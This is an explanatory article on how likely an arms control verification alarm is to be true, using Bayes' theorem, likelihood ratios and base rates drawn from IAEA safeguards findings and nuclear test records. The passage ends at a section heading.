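# How likely a treaty verification alarm is to be true, and how the assumed rate of cheating decides the response

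## Calculating the probability that an alarm is true

Arms control treaties limit or ban particular weapons and activities, and verification is how each party checks that the others are complying. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, lists five components of a verification regime: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The treaty language defines compliance. Monitoring is the collection of data, partly with satellites, radars and electronic surveillance that a country operates from outside the other's territory, and partly with inspectors and sensors inside it. Analysts then sort the data, compare sources and assemble a picture of what the other country is doing. In evaluation, the monitoring country decides whether that picture shows compliance or violation. If it seems to show a violation, the country has to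 decide how to respond, which Woolf calls resolution.

Any treaty verification regime will sometimes flag a party that has done nothing wrong. How often its alarms are true depends on the quality of the monitoring and on how common violations are, a factor people tend to overlook. Even a very good monitoring system will raise mostly false alarms if the parties almost never cheat, as a short calculation shows.

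### Collecting evidence and judging compliance

In ordinary speech, "verification" covers both collecting evidence and deciding what it proves, but specialists separate the two. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political-level judgement of whether a party is complying. Inspectors only monitor. They may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because that judgement may require information from sources that an inspection team in the field never sees. When a US president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department supplies a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies usually supply a separate one on monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

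The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up no independent body to rule on disputes, and each side analysed the data itself. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) concludes that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgement and sometimes rest more on political considerations than technical ones.

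That judgement is partly about politics and the wording of treaties, and partly about probability, because the evidence seldom settles the facts. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives an example from SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty forbade a modified missile to exceed the throw-weight (roughly, the payload) of the earlier version by more than 5%, and the study supposes that monitoring could establish a change of that size with only about 50% confidence. In such a case, an analyst can report only a probability that a violation took place. The same study defines a false alarm as an event with an innocuous source that sets off the process much as a violation would. A country can prevent false alarms at any stage by demanding a stronger signal, but it will then miss more real violations.

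### From a count of cases to a formula

Suppose a monitoring system uses all the information from its sensors and sources to produce one of two results, an alarm or silence. The monitored party has either violated the agreement or complied with it, so there are four possible outcomes: a true alarm, a missed violation, a false alarm and a correct silence.

Two numbers describe the system. The detection probability, h, is the probability of an alarm if there is a violation. The false alarm probability, f, is the probability of an alarm if there is no violation. Doctors call h the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f its specificity (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*).

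Officials have sometimes judged verification systems by h alone. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, cites a scale that US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in 1979, on which a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation was rated "high confidence" and a 10% to 50% chance was rated "low". The scale left out f. O'Neill objects that a system that declared a detection on any evidence, however weak, would get a perfect score because it would never miss a violation, even though it would also accuse every compliant party.

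A third number describes the parties and not the system. The prior probability, π, is the probability of a violation before anyone considers the alarm. (When it comes from a record of past cases, the usual name is the base rate.)

Now take a system that sounds in 95% of violations and in 1% of cases of compliance, so that h = 0.95 and f = 0.01. On Brown's scale it would rate as high confidence. Let it watch 10,000 cases, of which 10 are violations, which makes π equal to 0.1%. On average the outcomes fall out like this:

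| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Compliance | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The system catches nearly all the violations, but it also produces about 100 false alarms because it wrongly flags 1% of the many compliant cases. Of the 109.4 alarms, 9.5 are true, which is 8.7%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that there is a violation given that the alarm has sounded.

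The general formula comes from repeating the count with letters. Out of N cases, πN are violations, and the alarm sounds in πhN of them. The other (1 − π)N are cases of compliance, and the alarm sounds in (1 − π)fN of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

PPV = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for calculating the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence from the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it a mathematical triviality, though one of great value, because h and f are usually easier to find out than the PPV.

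In the formula, π, h and f must all refer to the same kind of case, such as one country's conduct over a year or one inspection of one site. If a country has 100 sites, and each compliant site independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, then a wholly compliant country has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm that year. An official who combines the 1% site-level rate with a country-level prior will therefore calculate a PPV that is far too high. With a country-level prior of 0.1% and any violation confined to one site, the correct probability of a violation, given at least one alarm in the year, is below 0.2%.

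### The same rule in odds

The formula is easier to use, and easier to argue about, in terms of odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. After an alarm, the odds of violation are the true alarms divided by the false ones, which is πh / ((1 − π)f). Pulling the two parts of that fraction apart gives

odds after the alarm = prior odds × h/f

where the prior odds are π/(1 − π). The multiplier h/f is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is under violation than under compliance. For the running example it is 0.95/0.01 = 95. With 10 violations to 9,990 cases of compliance, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 95 gives 95 to 999, and 95 out of 1,094 is again 8.7%.

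The attraction of this form is that it keeps apart two things which a single PPV figure blends together. O'Neill, who applies the rule to treaty verification, treats the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence from the verification system, while the prior comes from a government's general knowledge of the other side. An alarm with a ratio of 95 is strong evidence by most standards. It multiplies the odds by 95 wherever they started, and where they started makes an enormous difference:

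| Prior probability of violation | Violations in 10,000 cases | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Probability of violation after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% | 0.6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all cases are compliant in the first three rows and nine tenths are compliant in the last. The number of true alarms increases tenfold with each row. So the PPV rises almost in proportion to the prior when violations are rare, and flattens out only once most alarms are true. Given the same reading from the same equipment, someone who thinks violations happen once in a hundred cases should treat the alarm as about as likely to be true as false, while someone who thinks they happen once in a thousand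 should treat it as probably false.

The crossover, where an alarm is as likely to be true as false, comes when true and false alarms are equally numerous: πh = (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

π = f / (h + f)

which for the running example is 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%. This is a handy number to work out for any proposed system. If violations are rarer than that, most of the alarms will be false.

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a real case with an error rate close to the 1% in the running example. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police cameras scanned the faces of about 170,000 fans, and software compared them with those of wanted people. It flagged 2,470 fans, 2,297 of them wrongly. The wrong flags amounted to less than 1.4% of the crowd, but only 7% of the flags were correct. Few wanted people were at the match, so the software may well have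 been working as its makers intended despite the low share of correct flags.

### Raising h or lowering f

How much an alarm raises the odds of cheating depends only on h/f, so a designer can strengthen the alarm by raising h or lowering f. Lowering f helps much more if the system is already good at detection. With the 0.1% prior, making detection perfect (h = 1) raises the PPV only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false alarm probability to 0.5% raises it to 16%, cutting f to 0.1% raises it to 49%, and cutting f to 0.01% raises it to 90%.

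When h is already 0.95, reducing f can raise the PPV more than increasing h can, because h can grow by only about 5% before it reaches 1, whereas f can in principle fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. This isn't true of every system. If h were only 0.1, there would be room to improve either one, and doubling h would raise the PPV exactly as much as halving f.

The operator of a system chooses how much evidence will trigger the alarm, and that choice affects both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the tradeoff with the same counts as the running example, 10,000 government employees of whom 10 are spies. It assumes a lie detector more accurate than the research supports. If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail it, for a PPV of 0.5%. If they set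 it more strictly, only 2 spies and 39 loyal employees fail, and the other 8 spies pass. The likelihood ratio rises from about 5 to about 51, and the PPV rises to 4.9%. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much harm a missed spy does compared with a false suspicion, which the PPV doesn't measure.

O'Neill draws this trade-off as an "identification curve", which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic. It plots the detection probability h against the false alarm probability f for every possible threshold of evidence. A worthless test gives the diagonal, where alarms are equally likely with or without a violation. A better test gives a curve that bows up towards the corner where h is 1 and f is 0. The curve describes the test completely but contains no information about who is using it or why.

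The curve also shows that some alarms are stronger evidence than others. O'Neill complains of "detection-talk", the habit of speaking as if a violation were simply detected or not. The slope of the curve at the chosen threshold is the likelihood ratio of evidence that only just reaches the threshold. Because the curve gets flatter as it moves right, that slope is normally lower than h/f, which averages over all alarms from the marginal to the blatant. So a ratio of 95 is right for someone who knows only that the alarm sounded. An analyst who can see that the signal barely crossed the threshold should use a smaller number, and one who can see that it went far over should use a larger one.

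### What silence implies

The absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which in the running example is 0.05/0.99, or about one twentieth. If the prior probability of a violation is 0.1%, it falls to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

When there is no alarm, the probability of a violation depends much more on the detection probability, h, than on the false alarm rate, f. Raising h from 95% to 99% barely improves the PPV, but it cuts the probability of a violation after silence to about a fifth. Cutting f to zero would lower that probability by only about 1% of its value. A government that mainly wants reassurance therefore has reason to spend its money differently from one that mainly wants alarms it can act on.

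Silence is more reassuring about some kinds of violation than others, because h is seldom the same for all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce limits on AI hardware, measures hidden computing facilities by the number of H100s, a standard AI chip, that would match their computing power. It finds that without active concealment, facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection gets sharply worse below that. With active concealment, by its estimate, facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might stay hidden. If a system detected careless violations with probability 0.95 and well-hidden ones with probability 0.2, silence would cut a 0.1% prior to 0.005% for the careless kind but only to 0.08% for the well-hidden kind.

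Unless detection is perfect, the absence of alarms can never reduce the probability of cheating to zero. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* notes that evidence can prove non-compliance but never total compliance, because some violation may always have escaped notice. Ifft therefore advises that international organisations may know enough to say that a state is in non-compliance, but should be careful about certifying that a state is complying, since inspectors may not have visited the relevant sites or may have come at the wrong time. He adds that, taken to extremes, this principle would mean that no compliance question is ever resolved. Probabilities help because a fall from 0.1% to 0.005%, though well short of proof, may be all the reassurance a government needs.

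### Three statements that sound alike

People often run together three claims about a monitoring system:

- "The system is 99% accurate."
- "A compliant party triggers it 1% of the time."
- "This alarm is 99% likely to be true."

The first two hold for the running example at a prior of 0.1%. The third is wildly false, since the right figure is 8.7%.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. In the count of 10,000, it gets 9.5 violations and 9,890.1 compliant cases right, for an accuracy of 99.0%. When violations are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the system classifies compliant cases, and a high figure is easy to get. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The strict lie detector in the National Research Council's illustration classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but lets 8 of 10 spies through, and passing every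 employee without a test would be more accurate.

Some writers use "accuracy" more narrowly, for a test that is right equally often in both kinds of case, but accuracy in this sense still doesn't determine the PPV. Stallings (2014), in *The Base Rate Fallacy*, describes a medical test that is right 99.9% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 100 has the disease, 9% of the positive results are false, but if 1 in 10,000 has it, 91% are false.

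The second claim is about f, the probability of an alarm given compliance, and the third is about the probability of violation given an alarm. People easily mistake one conditional probability for its reverse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of US deaths in 2000, but the probability that someone of that age died during the year was 8.2%. The difference is easy to see when the subject is old age, but easier to miss with alarms, where "only 1% of compliant parties would have set this off" turns into "there is only a 1% chance that this party is compliant". In the running example, the chance that it is compliant is 91%.

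For the third claim to be true, the odds after the alarm would have to be 99 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 95, that requires a prior of about 51%, so a government would need to think a violation more likely than not before the alarm sounded. If the government kept the 0.1% prior, it would need a better system. With h still at 0.95, the false alarm probability would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 100,000.

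### Combining sensors

Using more than one sensor can help a great deal, depending on how the operator combines their readings and whether the sensors go wrong for the same reasons.

Suppose two sensors each have h = 0.95 and f = 0.01, and their errors are independent. If the system sounds only when both sensors trigger, it catches 90% of violations and its false alarm probability falls to 0.01%. The likelihood ratio is 9,025, and at a prior of 0.1% the PPV is 90%. If the system sounds when either sensor triggers, it catches 99.75% of violations, but its false alarm probability is nearly double that of a single sensor and the PPV is 4.8%.

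However, independence is a strong assumption, because two satellites that photograph the same odd-looking but innocent building will both raise suspicion about it. If the second sensor goes off in half of the cases where the first gives a false alarm, requiring both to trigger gives a false alarm probability of 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and the PPV is only 15%. Most of the gain from requiring both is lost, even though the two sensors agree.

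Extra sensors may also watch different routes to a violation, in which case they don't corroborate each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is then roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat needs to get past only one part and will pick the one where detection is least likely. False alarms, however, accumulate across the parts. Six separately monitored routes, each with a 1% false alarm probability, would together produce a false alarm in nearly 6% of compliant cases if their errors were independent. Even if every route had a detection probability of 0.95, the PPV at a 0.1% prior would be 1.6%, well below that of the single system.

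In each of these arrangements, the sensors change h and f, but the prior stays in the formula. Evidence can also be taken in sequence. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) does this for radar, using the probability after one return signal as the prior for the next. The first measurement still needs a prior from somewhere, and the paper acknowledges that this requirement has made Bayesian analysis controversial. Strong combined evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a likelihood ratio of 9,025, a prior of one in a thousand gives a PPV of 90%, but a prior of one in a million gives less than 1%.

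More elaborate models have the same need. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables each with its own table of probabilities, to model a nuclear arms inspection. The tables cover the measuring devices, the authentication of the equipment and the conduct of the inspection, and some have thousands of entries. The whole network depends on the variable for whether the host country is cheating. Its inputs include the inspecting nation's prior beliefs about which method the host would use to cheat, and the data behind such probabilities were sparse or missing.

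## Estimating the base rate of violation from past records

The first place to look for a prior is the history of the treaty itself or of similar treaties. An analyst estimates the base rate by dividing the number of violations by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. Deciding what to count is most of the work, and two analysts using the same history can reach base rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

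### Choosing the unit and the kind of violation

Statisticians call the group of past cases behind an estimate its reference class. The unit might be one party for one year, one site for one year, one inspection, or one recorded event such as a tremor. The choice matters because it can greatly change the number of cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use nuclear material peacefully, says that in 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states, with more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations.

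Suppose that, among those states, one violation starts every four years, at a single location. The base rate is then 0.13% per state-year, 0.02% per location-year and 0.008% per activity. If the example alarm, with its 95% detection and 1% false alarm probabilities, gave one result per state each year, its PPV would be 11%. The PPV would be 1.8% with one result per location each year and 0.8% with one per activity.

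The 1,300 locations are also only the ones the IAEA knows about. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A per-site rate is therefore reasonable for an alarm at a known plant, but it is little help in estimating whether a country has a secret one.

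The analyst also has to decide which kinds of violation to count. In most regimes, technical breaches, such as late or incomplete reports, are much more common than deliberate evasion, and deliberate evasion is more common than a programme large enough to matter militarily. A treaty's wording can make this classification contentious. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes how SALT II allowed each side to encrypt the radio signals from its missile tests, except where encryption impeded verification. Whether a given Soviet test counts as a violation therefore depends on how the analyst interprets "impede".

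Lumping kinds of violation together can also distort the false alarm probability, f. Suppose 5% of state-years contain a technical breach, and the alarm responds to technical breaches as readily as to weapons programmes. For someone who cares only about weapons programmes, every alarm from a technical breach is false, so f rises from 1% to 5.7%. If weapons programmes have a prior of 0.1%, the PPV drops from 8.7% to 1.6%.

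### The record of nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under the agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declaration. If the agency's staff, the Secretariat, find a breach, the Director General can report it to the 35-country Board of Governors, which decides whether it amounts to non-compliance.

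The UN disarmament research institute's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes eight cases that had reached the Board by then. In 2025, a second finding against Iran brought the total to nine.

| State | Year | Substance | How it first came out | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Nuclear weapons programme | Inspections that the UN Security Council ordered after the Gulf War | Finding |
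| Romania | 1992 | Laboratory reprocessing of nuclear fuel in 1985 | The next government disclosed it | No resolution |
| North Korea | 1993 | Inconsistencies over plutonium | IAEA inspections | Finding |
| Libya | 2004 | Over a decade of work on uranium enrichment | Libya announced it | Finding, with praise for cooperating |
| South Korea | 2004 | Unreported experiments, including enrichment of milligrams of uranium | South Korea declared it | Concern, no finding |
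| Egypt | 2005 | Repeated failures to report material and facilities | IAEA analysis | Concern, no finding |
| Iran | 2005 | Undeclared nuclear activities | Public reports in 2002 | Finding |
| Syria | 2011 | Undeclared reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 | Finding |
| Iran | 2025 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities | IAEA enquiries | Finding |

That makes six formal findings in five states, though they are easy to miscount. UNIDIR's summary groups Libya with Romania as cases in which the Board was satisfied with the corrective steps, but the 2004 resolution on Libya uses the term "non-compliance". Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the latest Iranian finding to June 2026, while the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) gives 12 June 2025. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards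 Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes the 2026 resolution as a follow-up. The Board's further resolutions against North Korea in 1994 and 2003 are best treated as part of the 1993 case.

The denominator, the number of state-years under comprehensive safeguards, is harder to estimate. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. Eight of them (the five recognised nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan) have agreements of other types, which leaves 183. The model for comprehensive agreements dates from 1972. If coverage grew in a straight line from zero in that year to 183 in 2025, the total is roughly 5,000 state-years. The straight line is an assumption, not historical data, but even if all 183 states had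 been under safeguards from the start, the total would be about 9,900, so the assumption can't have inflated the rates by much more than a factor of two.

| What counts as a violation | Cases | Rate per state-year | PPV of the running alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach that reached the Board | 9 | 0.18% | 15% |
| A formal finding of non-compliance | 6 | 0.12% | 10% |
| A programme that could have led to a bomb, leaving out Iran's disputed one | 4 | 0.08% | 7% |

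Six findings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval for the expected number of findings is about 2 to 13, which puts the rate of formal findings between 0.04% and 0.26% and the PPV between 4% and 20%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the findings were independent, and two of the six concern Iran.

These figures measure how often new cases come to light, not the share of time states spend in violation, which is larger because a violation can last for years. If the six violations lasted an average of ten years, they took up 60 state-years, or 1.2% of the total, and the PPV would be 54%. Doctors make the same distinction between a disease's incidence (the rate of new cases) and its prevalence (the share of people who have it).

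Whether prevalence or incidence makes the better prior depends on how long the monitoring has been running. In a new system's first year, any violation already under way could set off an alarm, so prevalence is the right prior. A system that has caught 95% of violations every year for several years will already have found nearly all the old ones. An alarm then almost certainly comes from a recent violation or an error, so incidence is the more accurate prior.

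### Explosions among earthquakes

For nuclear testing, the natural unit is a recorded event. Baker describes an international network of about 300 stations that pick up the waves and airborne particles that a test produces. The test-ban organisation that runs the network publishes bulletins of the events it locates, nearly all of which are earthquakes or otherwise non-nuclear. If we assume a round 30,000 events a year for illustration, the total from 2006 to 2025 is 600,000. North Korea declared six nuclear tests in that period, from October 2006 to 2017, which gives a base rate of one in 100,000.

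If an analyst applied the running alarm to every event, it would sound for five or six of the tests and about 6,000 other events, so its PPV would be 0.1%. For true alarms to be as common as false ones, the false alarm probability would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

The same six explosions can also be counted by state and year. They fell in five calendar years, and 190 states over 20 years make 3,800 state-years, so the rate is 5 in 3,800, or 0.13%, more than a hundred times the rate per event. For North Korea alone, the rate is five years in 20, or 25%.

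All three figures are correct. A seismologist who wants to know whether a particular tremor was an explosion needs the rate per event. A government that wants to know whether a country will test this year needs a rate per state-year, and using the world average for North Korea would be unreasonable. Mixing the rates leads to errors, such as taking the reassuring 0.13% as the prior for a single tremor.

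A seismologist can also narrow the reference class by location. If, for illustration, only 200 of the 600,000 events had occurred near North Korea's test site, the six tests would make up 3% of those 200, and the example alarm would have a PPV of 75% there. The prior would then already account for location, so the alarm's score for the event should not include it again.

North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty, so its six nuclear explosions did not violate it. Baker counts no clear violations of any nuclear test ban.

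### Violations that nobody found

A record contains only the violations that came to light. If a proportion d of them eventually did, the true number is about the recorded number divided by d. For the six formal findings:

| Share of violations that came to light | Estimated violations | Rate per state-year | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.12% | 10% |
| One half | 12 | 0.24% | 19% |
| One fifth | 30 | 0.6% | 36% |
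| One tenth | 60 | 1.2% | 54% |

Here d describes how violations were discovered in the past, including through spies, defectors and accidents, while h describes the alarm under discussion, which may belong to a much better system.

Nobody knows d, but how the known cases were discovered gives some idea of it. Of the eight in UNIDIR's account, only those of North Korea and Egypt began with the IAEA's ordinary work. The discovery of the other six depended on a lost war, a change of government, two confessions, public reports about secret facilities and an air strike. Such lucky events probably did not expose every violation. Romania's experiment went undetected for more than six years, and might well have remained so if the old government had survived.

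Large programmes are harder to hide. According to Baker, the weapons programmes that the older safeguards missed were either discovered by other states or abandoned before any produced a weapon. So a d of one half or more seems plausible for weapons programmes, while for laboratory experiments it could easily be one tenth. An analyst should choose d separately for each kind of violation instead of dividing the total count by a single value.

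Any record also undercounts violations in the most recent years, because they can take years to become known. Libya's enrichment work went on for over a decade before the government announced it, and South Korea's experiments of 2000 came to light in 2004. A violation that began in 2023 may not become known until the 2030s.

### Politics and mistakes

Non-compliance has no agreed definition. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that the term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements, and that the Board has never tried to define it. Alvira also warns against treating a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme, since the IAEA doesn't have to establish that one exists.

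The Board's votes have not followed a consistent rule. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* criticises the Board for treating Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt differently, in ways that could set unfortunate precedents. The Board expressed "grave concern" about Iran in September 2003 but waited two years to make a finding. Its 2025 finding concerned failures going back to 2019, and 19 of the 35 members voted for it, according to Saudi Gazette's *Global watchdog finds Iran failing to meet nuclear obligations* (2025). In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision risked politicising a technical matter.

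One remedy is to count the Secretariat's technical reports and ignore the votes. UNIDIR notes that member states didn't openly challenge the Secretariat's technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when they disagreed about what to do. Counting every case that reached the Board raises the rate by half, whereas accounting for undetected violations might require raising it tenfold.

Mistaken findings, by contrast, make the count too high. If only five of six findings were right, the analyst should multiply the count by five sixths before dividing by d. The safeguards record shows no strong sign of such errors. The finding against Syria seemed the most likely to be wrong, because in 2011 the Secretariat could say only that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor, but it has held up. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret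 nuclear activities* that the Board unanimously closed an investigation that had revealed a reactor configured to produce material for possible use in weapons.

Mistakes matter far more if the record consists of alarms and not confirmed cases. Over 5,000 state-years the running alarm would sound about 50 times even if nobody ever cheated. An analyst who knows h and f can correct for this. The share of cases that set off the alarm, a, is πh + (1 − π)f, and solving for the prior gives

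π = (a − f) / (h − f)

If the alarm sounded 60 times in 5,000, the alarm rate a is 1.2% and the estimated violation rate π is 0.2%. But chance typically moves a count of 50 false alarms up or down by about seven, and a total of 50 alarms would give an estimate of zero, so a raw count of alarms is nearly useless for estimating a violation rate well below the false alarm probability.

### Old records and new systems

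Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, and governments responded by strengthening safeguards. From 1997, states could adopt an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. None of the eight states in UNIDIR's account had one in force at the time of its breach. Iran still hadn't brought one into force in 2025, by which time 138 states with comprehensive agreements had.

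If that number also grew in a straight line, states have spent about 2,000 state-years under the protocol without a known case of non-compliance. The six findings then all fall in the other 3,000 state-years, a rate of 0.2%. This difference can justify using different priors for the two groups, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the protocol. The prospect of being caught may well deter some states from cheating. However, a government with something to hide is also less likely to accept the protocol, and because of the delays described above, some breaches under it may not have surfaced yet.

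Unverified years can't be counted as compliant. IAEA inspectors left North Korea in April 2009 and haven't returned. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna noted with "grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities. The IAEA also draws no conclusions for 13 states whose agreements contain an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material. Removing these 13 states from the denominator would raise the general rate of violation by less than a tenth. The effect on the estimate for a single state can be much larger, because years without inspections are not evidence that it complied.

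### When the record is empty

Many agreements have no known violations. Dividing zero violations by the number of years gives a prior of zero, which no alarm, however strong, could raise. The analyst therefore needs a way to estimate a small positive prior from a clean record.

Suppose a treaty has run for 300 treaty-years, say 30 parties for ten years each, without a known violation. If each treaty-year independently had a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Any higher rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of treaty-years gives approximately the same bound.

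Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary compliant year to the record, so k violations in n years give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/302, or 0.33%.

| Treaty-years with no known violation | 95% upper bound | PPV at the bound | Laplace estimate | PPV at the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 91% | 3.1% | 75% |
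| 300 | 1.0% | 49% | 0.33% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% | 3% |

The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic and shouldn't be used as a best guess. Laplace's rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which puts the expected rate at 50% before any evidence. Hardly anyone believes that about treaties. An analyst who began by expecting one violation in 1,000 treaty-years, and weighted that expectation as heavily as 1,000 years of observation, would arrive at a rate of 1/1,300, or 0.08%, and a PPV of 7%. So 300 clean years are compatible with judging the alarm as likely to be true as false, or with judging it probably false. That record rules out high rates but can't distinguish between low ones. A young agreement with only 30 treaty-years can't even rule out high rates.

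Two of the problems already described also affect these estimates. First, if only half of all violations are detected, 300 clean years count as about 150. The bound then rises to 2% and Laplace's estimate to 0.66%, giving PPVs of 66% and 39% respectively. Second, the years are not independent if cheating is the settled policy of a few governments. At the extreme, where each state either always cheats or never does, the record is equivalent to one observation of each of 30 honest states, and Laplace's rule would give a new member a 3% chance of being a cheat.

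Baker reports that the strongest monitoring system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures. This means that the systems caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. Those attempts still count toward the prior, which depends on how often states try to cheat, whether or not they are caught.

### From a general rate to one state

A general base rate gives Iran and Iceland the same probability of violation. An analyst can adjust it for a particular state with the odds form of Bayes' theorem, multiplying the general odds by how many times more common each relevant feature of that state is among violators than among compliant states.

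Capability is the easiest feature to handle. In mid-2025, 99 of the 183 states with comprehensive agreements had a small quantities protocol, the simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. None of the six findings concerned a state with one. If the proportion was the same in earlier years, all the violators had substantial nuclear activities, compared with only 46% of states overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. For a state with substantial nuclear activities, the base rate therefore rises from 0.12% to 0.26% and the PPV from 10% to 20%.

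The IAEA makes finer distinctions when it plans inspections. It estimates how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route (two years or less, two to five, or longer) and puts more effort into the short routes and the most sensitive material. These estimates determine where the agency looks, but they don't imply that a capable state is likely to cheat, and Japan or Germany would rightly object if they did.

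Motive is harder to measure than capability, and the two tend to go together, since states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build up a nuclear industry. Suppose violators are three times as likely as other states to have a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. Multiplying the base rate by 2.2 for capability and 3 for motive gives a prior of 0.78% and a PPV of 43%, but this counts the overlap twice. If, among capable states, violators are only 1.5 times as likely to have such a neighbour, the prior is 0.39% and the PPV 27%. The analyst therefore has to estimate each new ratio among states that share the features already counted.

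A state's record can raise or lower the estimated chance that it is cheating. The five states with findings accumulated about 121 state-years between their first finding and 2025, and one of them, Iran, received a second. That is a rate of 0.8% per state-year, seven times the general rate, though it rests on a single event. But Libya cooperated after its finding, and the IAEA concluded each year from 2008, at least up to UNIDIR's account in 2020, that all of Libya's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Treating Libya and Iran as equally suspect because both have had a finding would ignore most of the information in their records.

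The adjustment must also leave out whatever set off the alarm. Suppose a satellite photographs an odd new building, and the monitoring system raises an alarm based partly or wholly on that image. An official who raises the prior because of the building and then applies the alarm's likelihood ratio of 95 has counted the photograph twice. If the photograph provides all of the alarm's evidence, this double counting raises a 0.1% prior to 90% instead of the correct 8.7%.

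The simplest protection against counting evidence twice is to write down the prior, with the reasons for it, before the alarm. This isn't always enough, because the same information can arrive by two routes. The IAEA uses intelligence from governments, satellite images and published research alongside its own inspections. A government that gives the agency a tip, and later hears that the agency has concerns, may take this as independent confirmation even though the concerns are based partly on its tip. A country's conduct can also be counted twice. North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 was part of the case for that year's finding, so it couldn't also be used as past history to make the finding more believable.

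In 2008 the IAEA received information that the bombed building in Syria had been a reactor. A government that already had that information should not have become more suspicious just because the agency repeated it. The uranium particles that inspectors collected at the site that June were new evidence, and could justifiably raise the odds again.

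## Working with a prior that governments dispute

Past records and adjustments for individual states narrow the range of plausible priors, but careful analysts' estimates can still differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a trusting government puts the probability that a certain state is violating a treaty at 0.1%, and a suspicious government puts it at 10%. Both see the alarm from the running example, agree on how good the equipment is and apply Bayes' theorem correctly. The trusting government concludes that the alarm is 8.7% likely to be true, and the suspicious one concludes that it is 91% likely.

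### How an alarm can widen a disagreement

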